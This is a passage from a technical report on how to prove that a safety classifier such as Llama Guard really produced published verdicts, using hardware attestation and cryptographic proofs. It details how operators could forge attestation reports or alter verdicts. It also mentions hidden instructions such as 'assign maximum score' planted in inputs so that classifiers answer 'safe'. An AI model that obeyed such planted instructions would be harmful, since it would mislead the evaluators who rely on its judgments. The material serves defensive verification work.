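The program must receive the nonce before it starts classifying because the host can pause a VM at any time. If the program requested the nonce at the end, the operator could classify the responses in March, pause the VM, and resume it in June to get a June nonce. When the nonce comes first, the run must have happened between when the evaluator sent the nonce and when the report arrived. The chip identifier also shows which processor ran the VM, although some cloud providers use an alternative AMD key that hides the identifier.

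An operator can exploit each omission without breaking any hardware, and the signature, the certificates and the measurement will all be genuine:

| Left out | What the operator can do | False claim that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Weight hash | Load Llama Guard 3, or a copy fine-tuned to be lenient | Llama Guard 4 gave these verdicts |
| Template | Remove half of the hazard categories | The classifier looked for all 14 hazards |
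| Threshold, for a classifier with scores | Raise it from 0.5 to 0.9 | The verdicts follow the stated threshold |
| Inputs | Classify 10,000 harmless texts and attach the verdicts to the evaluator's responses | These are the verdicts on the evaluator's responses |
| Outputs | Change 100 verdicts after the run | The classifier flagged 200 responses |
| Nonce | Send the report and verdicts from March again | The classifier ran in June |
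| GPU attestation | Have an unprotected GPU return altered results | The measured program computed these verdicts |

An evaluator can adapt the design, for example to let the same program run several classifiers. The program then accepts any weights and includes their hash in R. The verifier has to check that hash, because the measurement no longer determines it.

Requesting a new report for each verdict could be inconvenient for a service that classifies one response at a time. The software can instead create a key pair inside the VM, put the hash of the public key into one report, and sign every verdict with the private key. Cohere does something similar with an encryption key. The customer's program encrypts each request so that only the attested machine can read it, and the machine encrypts its response too. This protects the customer, but an outsider can't use it to check what the machine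 answered, so a signature on each verdict is better evidence for a published result.

Jin and colleagues' Proof-of-Guardrail is a working system that attests a safety check in roughly this way. All designs of this kind share a weakness: SEV-SNP measures the software only once, at launch. Thomas and colleagues point out that Linux in a protected VM is as vulnerable to malicious input as Linux anywhere else. If an attacker could write a response that takes over the program reading it, they could change verdicts and still get a valid report.

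The simplest precaution is to build the image without remote login or anything else the classifier doesn't need. Thomas and colleagues go further and measure the running kernel again for each attestation. In their main test system, which filtered messages between two networks, attestation reduced performance by about 1.3%.

### Adding a GPU

Most operators will run Llama Guard 4 on a GPU. SEV-SNP protects the VM's memory but not an ordinary GPU attached to the machine, so the weights and inputs would leave the protected memory to reach the GPU, and the results would return from it. A dishonest operator could change any of these on the way.

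Nvidia's newer data-centre GPUs have a confidential-computing mode with its own signed reports. But Intel explains that a GPU on its own is not a complete TEE. It depends on a protected VM on the main processor, and the two exchange keys to create an encrypted channel. For an attested GPU run, the VM should do the following before it sends any data:

1. Send the GPU a nonce and get a signed report.
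2. Check that the report comes from a genuine Nvidia GPU whose certificate is still valid.
3. Compare the GPU's firmware and driver with approved versions, and confirm that debugging is off and confidential mode is on.
4. Set up the encrypted channel with that same GPU.

Cohere's service sends the GPU's report to an Nvidia attestation service, which compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia has signed. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists what the result contains, including whether each certificate is valid, expired or revoked, and whether the revocation response was fresh or could have been a replay.

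The measured program should check the GPU. If the operator can collect the processor and GPU reports separately, it can take them from two different computers and do the actual work on neither. The program can also add a hash of the GPU's report to R so that readers can see which GPU it accepted.

An evaluator with a small classifier and plenty of time can avoid this problem by having the classifier run overnight on the main processor.

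### An operator who owns the machine

SEV-SNP is designed to protect against hostile host software, but it assumes that whoever holds the machine won't attack the hardware. Asad and colleagues note that in a cloud data centre, the same company usually controls both the host software and the hardware. Trusting whoever holds the machine is reasonable if the evaluator only fears a rogue administrator, but much harder to accept if the machine is in the operator's own building and the operator wants a low flag rate.

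Until recently, evaluators could assume that attacks on the hardware were too expensive to worry about. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that an earlier estimate for equipment to observe a server's memory traffic was about $170,000. They observed it for under $1,000, using second-hand parts and basic tools. Their attack, first disclosed in October 2025, extracted signing keys from Intel machines with Intel's highest trust status. With such a key, they could sign any report they liked for SGX and TDX, two Intel TEEs. TDX, like SEV-SNP, protects whole VMs.

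*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, describes a forged TDX report that contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at the highest trust level. The attack took about 15 minutes. WireTap, a similar attack on SGX in machines with older memory, took under 45 minutes.

A third attack from 2025, Battering RAM, was even cheaper. KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop it, says the module costs less than 50 euros and requires limited physical access to the motherboard. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, reports that the attack gave access to SGX memory and falsified attestation on SEV-SNP. BadRAM, an earlier attack from the same group, used $10 of equipment, according to SecurityWeek. AMD responded to BadRAM by adding a memory check at startup, and attestation reports now show whether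 the machine completed it.

| Attack | Access needed | What the researchers showed | Equipment cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Physical | Forged reports for Intel SGX | about $1,000 |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Physical | Read and changed SGX memory; falsified AMD SEV-SNP attestation | under $50 |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Physical | Forged reports for Intel SGX and TDX; extracted a signing key from an AMD SEV-SNP VM | under $1,000 |
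| Fabricked (2026) | Host software | Forged reports for AMD SEV-SNP | none |
| Root seed extraction (2026) | Host software and firmware | Forged SEV-SNP reports on EPYC Milan for any firmware version | none |

TEE.fail compromised less on AMD's hardware than on Intel's. On AMD's, the researchers extracted a key that a program was using inside the VM, not the chip's own attestation key. This would still be serious for a service that signs each verdict with a key from inside the VM, because an operator who stole that key could sign false verdicts while the hardware report that certifies the key remained genuine. Putting R directly into each report avoids depending on such a key.

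Chuang and colleagues used forged TDX reports to pass off an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. They then ran two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, without any TEE protection while passing Nvidia's check. A genuine GPU report is therefore weak evidence of what a machine ran if the operator can forge the processor's report.

An operator who only wants to avoid the cost of running the classifier has little reason to attempt any of this, since a hosted Llama Guard 4 is cheap. An operator whose product launch depends on a 2.0% rate instead of 3.0% might well be willing to spend $1,000. Some descriptions of the technology omit this risk. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, part of a security guide, quotes a digital-asset company's claim that hardware enclaves are tamper-proof against physical access. The 2025 results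 contradict that claim.

### Attacks by software alone

Two results from 2026 are more worrying because they didn't require anyone to open the server. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) showed that malicious host software could mislead AMD's Secure Processor during startup, read and change a protected VM's memory, and forge attestation reports. Tom's Hardware reports that the attack worked every time and didn't need to run code in the victim's VM. SEV-SNP is meant to withstand hostile host software, so the attack broke the protection AMD promises.

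Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the secret from which EPYC Milan chips, the first generation with SEV-SNP, derive their signing keys. They reported the two parts of the attack to AMD in January and April 2026, and have since published the code. Someone who has a chip's secret can derive its signing key for every firmware version, so updating the firmware or requiring a recent version doesn't stop a forger who already has the secret.

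Each chip has its own secret, and the certificate shows the processor family. An evaluator can therefore protect itself from this attack by refusing reports from Milan machines, which AMD sells as the EPYC 7003 series. This could exclude a lot of older servers, but otherwise the evaluator would be accepting reports that an operator could have forged with published code.

The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (September 2026) described another hardware attack that breaks the memory protection of both platforms. The Hacker News also covered two more attacks on SEV-SNP, Mior and Skyfall. AMD published fixes for its components on August 12 but planned to give server makers the complete firmware only in November and December, so many machines probably remain unprotected in October 2026.

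A likelihood ratio shows how much these attacks weaken the evidence. Suppose honest operators always pass the attestation check, and the measured program binds everything in the table of omissions. If one in 50 dishonest operators could forge a report, passing has a likelihood ratio of 50 and raises the odds that the run was genuine from 9 to 1 to 450 to 1. If half of them could, because they own Milan servers and the code is public, the ratio is only 2 and the odds rise to 18 to 1. Both forgery rates are invented, but they illustrate that a valid report can be very strong or quite weak evidence, depending on who has the machine and which chip is in it.

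### The vendors' replies

AMD and Intel don't dispute that the physical attacks work. *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD's reply to TEE.fail, says AMD plans no mitigations because physical attacks are outside SEV-SNP's scope. AMD gave the same answer to Battering RAM in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. Intel declined to issue a CVE (an entry in the public list of security flaws) for WireTap or Battering RAM, pointing out that a 2021 publication had already excluded such attacks.

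The companies have a fair argument, since they stated these limits before anyone demonstrated the attacks. The limits also have a technical cause. According to Chuang and colleagues, current server TEEs use a simpler form of memory encryption than Intel's earlier PC chips did, partly to protect up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes. Intel has indicated that an update can't change this in existing processors, so the researchers expect the attack to remain possible for the foreseeable future. But many buyers use TEEs because they don't want to trust the operator, and these limits remove much of the benefit for them.

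Vendors do fix flaws that hostile software can exploit. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability*, for example, announces mitigations for an attack by a malicious host. AMD sometimes also addresses flaws it considers out of scope. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, published in August 2026, covers one that requires physical access, for which AMD had already released firmware as an additional precaution. The notice also lists a bit in the platform information that accompanies the fix on server chips. Attestation reports include this information, so a verifier can check the bit instead of relying on the operator's claim that it installed the update.

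Intel says an integrity mode on its fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors can provide additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM, which alter memory. It doesn't make this claim for WireTap, which only observes memory traffic.

Vendors can also revoke a stolen key, after which verifiers should reject everything signed with it. The TEE.fail researchers set up a bot that generated fake reports with a genuine Intel key. In November 2025, Intel updated its revocation lists and asked verifiers to download the new version. The verification tool supplied with the bot contained an old copy of the list and kept accepting the fakes, as would any other verifier that hadn't updated its copy.

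Revocation works only if the vendor finds out which key was extracted. The researchers published their results, but an operator could extract a key from its own server and secretly use it to sign its own safety results, and Intel wouldn't know to revoke that key. Intel asks people to report keys they suspect have been misused. An evaluator could at least re-run a sample of the items and compare the verdicts, because forging a report doesn't make false verdicts match the classifier's.

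### Knowing who holds the machine

The physical attacks become much less likely if the evaluator can establish that the machine is in a well-guarded data centre that the operator doesn't control. The Ritual employee's essay treats custody of the hardware as a separate claim, since encrypted memory and a valid measurement don't show who has it.

The large cloud companies differ in how well they can support the claim. According to the essay, Google's protected VMs have no Google signature that ties the hardware to a Google building. Google publishes their firmware, so someone could run it on a machine in a basement and get a report that looks the same. Google's Confidential Space service, which runs a customer's packaged application, issues tokens signed by Google. A classifier could run there, but the evaluator would then rely on Google's verifier.

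Microsoft's Azure provides a certificate showing that the VM is in its cloud, but the hardware measurement covers a layer of Microsoft's own software, not the customer's operating system, and outsiders can't confirm that this layer matches its published source. Amazon's Nitro system produces a single, easily checked document signed by Amazon. But Nitro lacks the kind of encrypted memory that AMD and Intel offer, and the evaluator has to trust Amazon completely.

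Intel has published a mechanism called Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which the company that holds a machine signs a statement about that specific processor. Smaller hosting companies could use it too, but the tools were not yet available when the essay appeared in 2026. Chuang and colleagues describe a stricter approach in which users accept only specific processors known to be in secure locations. They say several blockchain projects are introducing this or similar location checks.

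A rough location isn't enough. The 44 km radius from Alpay and Alpay's network measurements, for instance, could include the operator's garage. A signed statement is only as reliable as its signer, so if the operator owns the data centre and signs for its own machine, the evaluator still has to trust the operator's signature.

Most evaluators' best option is probably to have the operator rent the machine from an independent cloud company that will vouch for its location. The operator then can't open the server or load old firmware onto it, and a hardware attack would need help from the cloud company's staff, who have much less to gain from the safety classifier's flag rate than the operator does.

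## Attested guardrails and audits that have been built

Jin and colleagues built Proof-of-Guardrail, which comes close to an attested safety-classifier run. It is for people who chat with an AI agent (a language model that can use tools) on someone else's server. The agent's developer says that a guardrail, a safety check that can block or change output, screens every answer, and the user wants evidence of this. One of the two experiments used Llama Guard 3 as the guardrail.

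### A measured wrapper in a Nitro Enclave

The system runs in an AWS Nitro Enclave, an isolated virtual machine in Amazon's cloud whose attestations Amazon signs. The developer's agent may contain trade secrets, so the enclave keeps it private and measures only the public software around it:

1. Nitro takes a measurement m of the enclave's image at launch. The image contains a small Linux system, the guardrail with its settings, and a wrapper program f that handles all messages to and from the agent.
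2. The developer loads the private agent, s, into the running enclave.
3. For a user's input x, the wrapper runs the agent under the guardrail and gets the response r = f(x, s).
4. The wrapper computes d = Hash(x, r) and requests a signed document that contains m and d.
5. The user checks Amazon's signature, compares m with the value for the published image, and hashes x and r to check d.

The agent can reach a language model only through a local proxy that applies the guardrail to inputs, tool calls and outputs, so it can't bypass the guardrail by contacting a model directly. An agent that could run commands inside the enclave might still interfere with the wrapper. Jin and colleagues therefore suggest letting the developer supply only prompts, which can't execute code.

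They simulated three kinds of tampering, changing a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the signed document in 100, and the response in another 100. Verification failed every time, as it should have. This confirms that they implemented the checks correctly, but any sound hash and signature would catch such changes, so the results provide little evidence about attacks on things the checks don't cover.

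The enclave made the guardrail and the agent's responses 25% to 38% slower. The paper reports an average of 34%, which matches the mean of its two measurements on ToxicChat. The mean of all four measurements, including a test with a fact-checking guardrail, is 30%. Creating an attestation took about 98 milliseconds, and checking it took 5 milliseconds. The rented machine cost 19 cents an hour, 18.5 times as much as a small ordinary one, mainly because all the enclave's software has to fit in memory.

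Jin and colleagues also put an agent on Telegram, where it can attach a proof to its answers. In their example, a user asks whether to put $20,000 of savings into a new crypto token, and the agent advises against it. This version leaves the user's question, x, out of the commitment, so the proof shows that the answer went through the guardrail but not which question it answered. Someone could therefore present the answer as a reply to a different question.

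### The classifier outside the enclave

The experiments used external services for every model call, so Llama Guard 3 ran outside the enclave and the wrapper got its verdicts through OpenRouter. The attestation covers the wrapper, the request it sends and what it does with the reply, but not the remote machine that produced the verdict.

If the remote machine had run a smaller model or a keyword filter instead, the signature, m and d would still have been correct, so the verification could not have detected the substitution. None of the simulated attacks replaced the remote classifier.

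The wrapper can check the server's certificate to confirm that it has reached OpenRouter and that nobody altered the messages on the way. But this doesn't show which model ran, and OpenRouter passes the request on. Jin and colleagues acknowledge this and let the verifier decide whether to trust the external services. Trusting them may be reasonable for the user of an agent, who mostly worries that the developer skipped the guardrail, because the host of Llama Guard has no obvious reason to help the developer cheat.

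The evaluator in the running example is in a worse position, because the operator is the remote host. The operator could run the published wrapper in an enclave but have it request verdicts from the operator's own unprotected server, which could return 200 "unsafe" verdicts instead of 300. The proof would be valid whether the server returned 200 or 300, so it would have a likelihood ratio of 1 for the verdict claim.

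To enclose the classifier as well, Jin and colleagues would have needed to bind its weights, template and verdicts to the attestation, as in the SEV-SNP design. The weights alone take up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Nitro Enclaves have no GPU, so the classifier would have had to run on CPU cores or in a different TEE.

The Llama Guard check took 547 milliseconds with the enclave and 421 without, but a remote host did the classification in both cases. We can therefore infer almost nothing from this slowdown about the overhead of an attested classifier.

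The proposal *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* would run an open-source language model itself inside a TEE. It suggests that an AI company could use this to monitor customers' conversations for misuse while proving to them that it can look only for certain things.

Running Llama Guard 3 inside an enclave would not have made its labels more accurate. On ToxicChat, it flagged 54% of the unsafe items, and 59% of the items it flagged were unsafe, which gives an F1 score (the harmonic mean of the two) of 0.56. The guardrail also has to be public for users to recognise its measurement, so a dishonest developer can test answers against a copy until harmful ones get through. Jin and colleagues recommend that users insist on a guardrail the community considers best practice, and they warn developers not to advertise the proof as evidence of safety.

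### Model, audit code and data in one enclave

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, put the model itself inside. They wanted a regulator or customer to be able to learn how a model did on a benchmark without the owner revealing the weights or the auditor revealing the questions. Their protocol works like this:

1. The enclave starts from a public image, creates a key pair, and publishes an attestation that contains the public key.
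2. The model's owner and the auditor each check the attestation. The owner then encrypts the model so that only this enclave can read it, and the auditor does the same with the test code and data.
3. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither side's code can interfere with the measuring software.
4. The enclave attests to the hashes of the model, code and data together with the overall result, and publishes this in a transparency log.

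Users can later talk to the model in another enclave, which loads only weights with the same hash. Each answer comes with an attestation linking the model, prompt, answer and audit result.

In the paper's pseudocode, the call that creates the audit attestation includes the hashes of the model, code and data but not the result. This is probably a mistake, since the text says the attestation binds the result. Code that followed the pseudocode literally would produce a report that remained valid even if someone changed the result on its way to the log.

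The prototype, also on Nitro, ran Llama 3.1 8B on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Schnabl and colleagues quantised the model to 4 bits to save memory. They compared it with the same 4-bit model outside an enclave and with the 16-bit version on a GPU:

| | Enclave, 4 cores | Ordinary processor, 4 cores | L40S GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
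| Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave costs 2.2 times as much as the ordinary processor, mainly because it needs a larger machine to have four cores of its own. At the listed prices, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's summary gives 21.7 times, but that is the ratio for the ordinary processor (2.61 / 0.12).

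At these speeds, writing 10,000 answers of 200 tokens each would take a model about 12 and a half days and $116 in the enclave, compared with under three hours and $2.40 on the GPU. The wait would be a bigger problem for an evaluator than the price. A classifier such as Llama Guard would finish much sooner because it writes only a few tokens per verdict.

The toxicity figure also depends on a classifier, which Schnabl and colleagues describe, for their quantisation tests, as a small model based on DistilBERT. Under the protocol, the classifier would be part of the audit code, and the attestation would cover its hash. The paper doesn't make clear whether the prototype ran it inside the enclave or applied it to the answers afterwards. If it was applied afterwards, the 2.4% would depend on an unattested classifier, as the verdicts in Proof-of-Guardrail do.

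Auditing a quantised copy leaves another gap if the owner deploys the full model. A preparatory enclave run can attest that the quantised copy came from the full model, but not that the two behave alike. In a separate test, 2-bit, 4-bit and 8-bit copies gave 10, 12 and 11 toxic answers respectively to 500 prompts. Schnabl and colleagues take this as a sign that quantisation may matter little for toxicity. But each rate has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, so the test could easily have missed an increase from 2% to 3%.

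### Attested GPUs

Schnabl and colleagues estimated that a version with a protected GPU would reduce the overhead to as little as five times, and noted that the technology could not yet combine several GPUs. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, have since put the overhead of Nvidia's confidential mode at about 5% to 7% in normal use. They also report a test of GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight protected GPUs. Their company, Tinfoil, sells this kind of hosting.

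The best-known trial, described in *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), ran Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a model whose weights Google keeps secret, on a protected H100 GPU in Google's cloud. The secret test prompts came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry group MLCommons, and from Singapore's AI Safety Institute, which wanted to test for content harmful in Singapore's context. In the August 2026 announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) say that the evaluators could not see the weights and Google could not see the prompts. OpenMined, the non-profit that makes the software that coordinated the two sides, says in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that Google could not see the responses either.

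OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes an earlier pilot that involved staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. In place of secret material, the pilot used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a public biology dataset. The Google trial is stronger evidence that organisations will entrust real secrets to an enclave.

Each side can hide parts of its code from the other, provided that the hidden code calls only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. This protects secrecy, but it is less useful for showing that a result is genuine. Hidden code could change every third "unsafe" verdict to "safe" using only counting and comparison, without sending any data out. Everyone who relies on the result of an attested classifier run should therefore be able to see the code that reads and counts the verdicts.

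The physical attacks of 2025 required only access to the machine, not help from a chip maker, although Trask and colleagues argue that breaking the enclave's guarantees would require the cloud provider and the chip maker to collude. In this trial, Google owned the model being tested and ran the data centre, so the evaluators had to trust Google not to attack its own hardware. Google would risk a great deal by doing so, but the same arrangement would be much less convincing with a small, little-known operator.

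### Attesting one verdict or a whole evaluation

PAL\*M, a system that combines Intel's TDX with an Nvidia H100, comes with precise definitions of what to attest. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, specify for each operation which inputs and outputs the enclave has to hash. Two of the definitions fit a safety classifier. With M for the model and T for its tokenizer, they are:

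- Single inference: h(query), h(M), h(T), h(response)
- Evaluation: h(M), h(T), h(test data), h(metric)

The signed report also contains the operation's name and the requester's challenge, and the hashes include an attestation from the GPU. The requester can share the report with people who took no part in the run, which makes it suitable for supporting a published safety rate.

For one verdict, the query would be the filled-in template, and the response would be "safe" or "unsafe" with its category. Creating an attestation took about a second in the researchers' dataset tests, so attesting 10,000 verdicts one by one could add nearly three hours.

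The evaluation definition needs only one attestation, but its output contains only the metric, here the 2.0%, so a reader could not check individual verdicts or choose some to re-run. The evaluator should therefore have the enclave hash the complete list of verdicts as part of the output.

Chantasantitam and colleagues report that PAL\*M adds less than 11% overhead for common operations. Their baseline is the same TDX machine without PAL\*M's measurements, so the figure excludes the overhead of TDX itself.

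Large datasets can cost much more. Data on an unprotected disk, like weights stored there, can change between hashing and use, so PAL\*M hashes each record at the moment it reads it. Training software often reads records in random order, and an ordinary hash chain would give a different result each time. PAL\*M instead multiplies the records' hashes in a finite field (arithmetic on a fixed, finite set of numbers):

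MSH = h(record₁ ‖ 1) × h(record₂ ‖ 2) × … × h(recordₙ ‖ n).

The product is the same whatever order the hashes are multiplied in, so each hash also covers its record's index. The operator therefore can't swap two records without changing the product.

On several gigabytes of books, this raised the running time of one analysis from 332 to 577 minutes, an increase of 74%. The paper lists the increase as 42.5% because it divides the extra time by the longer total. When the data fitted into protected memory, the enclave could hash it once at the start, which added about four seconds. The 10,000 responses in the example come to perhaps 40 megabytes, so this protection would add almost no time to an evaluation.

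Chantasantitam and colleagues also used Tamarin, a program that searches a formal description of a protocol for possible attacks, to confirm that their protocol meets its security goals. The result assumes that there are no physical attacks and that the processor and GPU are sound.

### Records around the model

An input can be compromised before it reaches the enclave. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* addresses this in a design for a funding agency that uses a language model to score applications. An applicant might hide an instruction such as "assign maximum score" in white text or in a PDF's metadata, so software first cleans each document. The enclave then signs a bundle containing hashes of the original file, the cleaned text, the full model input and the output, plus a timestamp from an outside service.

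A safety classifier has a similar weakness, since a response from the model under test could contain an instruction to answer "safe". An operator who removes such instructions should keep both the original and the cleaned text. In the grant design, the cleaning happens outside the enclave, so the attestation doesn't show that the cleaned text came from the original. To check this, an auditor has to repeat the cleaning under the same rules and compare the hashes.

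The paper is a design without measurements. It includes a useful list of things attestation would not prove even if everything worked:

- that the model is accurate or unbiased
- that the scoring criteria make sense
- that the training data was free of bias
- that the chip's keys and firmware are sound
- that the cleaning step catches every hidden instruction

For a safety classifier, the scoring criteria correspond to the hazard categories. If those categories leave out a kind of harm, an attested run will leave it out every time. Under the design, an independent body should keep the list of approved hashes, because an agency that keeps its own list could approve any model it likes.

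Some machines have no TEE but have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a component that stores hashes of the software a computer loads and signs them on request. The signed statement is called a quote. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, tried to tie a signed record of an agent's action to a quote by including a hash of the action's outcome and a nonce. In his tests, the appraisal accepted a fresh quote from a machine in the expected state, reported a mismatch when he changed the model's measurement, reported an expired quote when he replayed an old one, and rejected a forged outcome presented with a genuine quote.

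The experiment shows little more than that the binding works as a protocol. Sokolov used a software emulator in place of a TPM and a synthetic record in place of a real agent's. The model's measurement was a made-up value instead of the hash of a model file. He discloses all this and names real hardware with a properly measured model as the next step.

A real TPM would still sign whatever outcome hash the computer's software submits. For a classifier run, the measurements would also have to cover the program that submits the hash, and the machine would have to block other programs from accessing the TPM.

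### Software and weights that stay secret

All these checks become harder if the operator won't publish its software, because a measurement then shows only that some fixed program ran. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, October 2026), a separate paper from the Cambridge team's *Attestable Audits*, proposes a way around this with two certificates from enclaves whose own software is public.

A build enclave compiles the secret source code S and certifies that the code with hash h(S) compiles to a program with measurement m. An audit enclave runs agreed checks on the same code and certifies the results for h(S). When the operator's machine reports measurement m, the verifier can link m to h(S), and h(S) to the audit results, without seeing the source code.

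What this proves depends on the audit. Imamura built a small version of the audit enclave on Intel's SGX. It checks a Python script's syntax and scans the script with Bandit, a tool that looks for security flaws. The prototype creates certificates but doesn't implement the rest of the chain, and the paper gives no timings. A script that changes every third "unsafe" verdict to "safe" has valid syntax and no obvious security flaw, so it would probably pass both checks. A relevant audit would have to feed the program known classifier outputs and check that the verdicts come out unchanged.

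The same idea could be useful for closed classifiers. Imamura sketches a version that uses a benchmark to audit a model with secret weights. An audit enclave would certify that weights with a certain hash got a certain score, and an open-source server in another enclave would report the hash of the weights it has loaded. If the hashes matched, an evaluator would know that the verdicts came from the classifier that, say, caught 69% of unsafe outputs in the audit. This would be evidence about the classifier's quality, which Proof-of-Guardrail doesn't provide.

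However, the developer can choose which certificates to show. It could obtain genuine certificates for tests of a classifier on 20 datasets and publish only the best score. Imamura proposes that those who rely on the results should prescribe the audit.

Some auditors want to study a closed model's internal values as well as its answers. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, argued for such access and examined how to secure it. Pour Demain, the Brussels think tank where Farrell worked, has since published a whitepaper with a design for it. According to McCann-Sayles and Verma, the design brings the owner's weights and the auditor's tests together in an enclave, where the auditor can record or alter the model's activations and export controls limit what leaves. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* (2026) proposes a very similar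 architecture, with a standard interface that gives auditors analytical signals but not the raw weights. Such access could let an auditor find out why a closed classifier missed certain responses.

Pour Demain tested the approach on Tinfoil's platform with vllm-lens, a tool from the UK's AI Security Institute that copies out activations as a model runs. Confidential mode added 33% to 38% to the running time, far more than the usual 5% to 7%. Inference software normally records the hundreds of GPU operations needed for each token and replays them with a single command. Because vllm-lens can't read activations during a replay, it makes the processor send every operation separately, and confidential mode encrypts the traffic between processor and GPU.

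Most of the delay came from switching off the replay, not from the confidentiality protection. In one set of timings, switching off the replay alone lengthened a run from 0.45 to 1.59 seconds, and adding both the protection and the tool brought it to 2.17 seconds. McCann-Sayles and Verma think a redesigned tool could switch off the replay only for the layers an auditor wants to study.

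## Cryptographic proofs that a model produced an output

With a cryptographic proof of inference (running a trained model on an input), an evaluator can check a verdict without the classifier's weights, which a re-run needs, and without relying on the chip or whoever holds it, as hardware attestation does. The operator publishes a commitment to the weights once, a short value that it can't later match to different weights. With each verdict, it supplies a proof that the verdict follows from the committed weights and the evaluator's input. Anyone can check the proof on an ordinary computer. If the proof is also zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing else about the weights, so the method could work for a closed classifier.

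### A proof for one matrix product

Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication, so one small product is enough to show the idea. Suppose the operator's secret weight matrix W has rows (2, 1) and (4, 3), and the input is x = (3, 5). The correct result is y = Wx = (11, 27), because 2×3 + 1×5 = 11 and 4×3 + 3×5 = 27. The evaluator wants to check y without knowing W.

Before the run, the operator extends each row. The first row, 2 and 1, contains the values of the line 2 − t at t = 0 and t = 1, so the operator adds the line's values at t = 2 and t = 3. It extends the second row the same way, using the line 4 − t. It then hashes each column of the extended table and publishes the commitment, a single hash that covers all four columns.

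Once the operator has claimed a value for y, the evaluator picks random multipliers, say r = (6, 2). The operator replies with u, which should be 6 times the first row plus 2 times the second, or (20, 12). The evaluator checks that two numbers agree:

r · y = 6×11 + 2×27 = 120 and u · x = 20×3 + 12×5 = 120.

An operator who had claimed (11, 28) would need u · x to equal 122, and could make it so by sending a false u such as (19, 13). The evaluator therefore extends u along its own line, picks a column at random and asks the operator to reveal the committed weights in that column.

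| | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First row of W | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Second row of W | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Correct u | 20 | 12 | 4 | −4 |
| False u | 19 | 13 | 7 | 1 |

At t = 2, the revealed weights give 6×0 + 2×2 = 4, which matches the correct u but not the false one. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so any false u would be wrong in at least three of the four columns.

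Real systems use much longer rows and do the arithmetic on remainders after division by a large prime, which makes a lucky r extremely unlikely. Song's FlashProve-Next opens 123 columns, and a false combination passes with probability of about 2⁻¹⁰⁶. The small example reveals some weights. A zero-knowledge system avoids this by checking the columns inside a further proof that hides their contents.

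To cover a whole model, the operator also commits to the intermediate values, and the proof links each layer's output to the next layer's input.

### Integer versions of a model

The two sides of each check have to match exactly, but GPUs round their results. vaamx's *gkr sumcheck practitioner guide* explains that production models run in 8-bit integers or 16-bit floating point, while most proof systems convert the model to fixed-point numbers, which behave like integers. The proof therefore applies to the converted model.

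Song cites a 2026 system by Lim and Yong whose fixed-point model chose the same next token as the 32-bit original only about 85% of the time. Two versions of a classifier would probably agree more often than that, because most responses are easy to label, but borderline verdicts could flip. An honest operator that serves the floating-point classifier can't prove a verdict if the fixed-point version gives a different one. It could avoid this by using the fixed-point version for serving as well as for proving.

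FlashProve-Next tries to avoid the conversion by taking the values the GPU actually computed and checking each operation within a rounding tolerance calculated for that operation. In Song's tests on five models, none of about 3.8 million honest computations on a recent Nvidia GPU fell outside the tolerance.

This depends on the operator's settings. By default, the machine-learning library PyTorch lets the GPU add up some partial results at lower precision. With that default, 2,268 of 3,024 checked results from two kinds of matrix product in a small model exceeded the tolerance, by a factor of up to 31. An honest operator using the default would therefore have failed to produce a proof. The stricter arithmetic slowed the model by only 1% to 3%.

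### Costs from 2024 to 2026

*Verifiable Evaluations of Machine Learning Models Using zkSNARKs* (South et al., 2024) proposed using such proofs for benchmark results, to let a developer show that a model with secret weights had reached its stated score. For language models, producing these proofs was very slow at the time. According to Song, a 2024 system called ZKML took about an hour on 128 virtual processor cores to prove one run of a GPT-2 model with 81 million parameters. zkLLM, from the same year, took 803 seconds on an A100 GPU for Llama 2 13B, which is about the size of Llama Guard 4. At that speed, proving 10,000 verdicts would take one GPU 93 days.

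In 2025, Qu, Sun and colleagues presented *zkGPT*, a faster proof system for GPT-2 that Song reports takes 21.8 seconds. But in February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* still called zero-knowledge proofs infeasible for large models. It proposed a less compute-intensive approach, which builds on methods for running a model on private inputs and provides some guarantees about the run by computing a few extra tokens.

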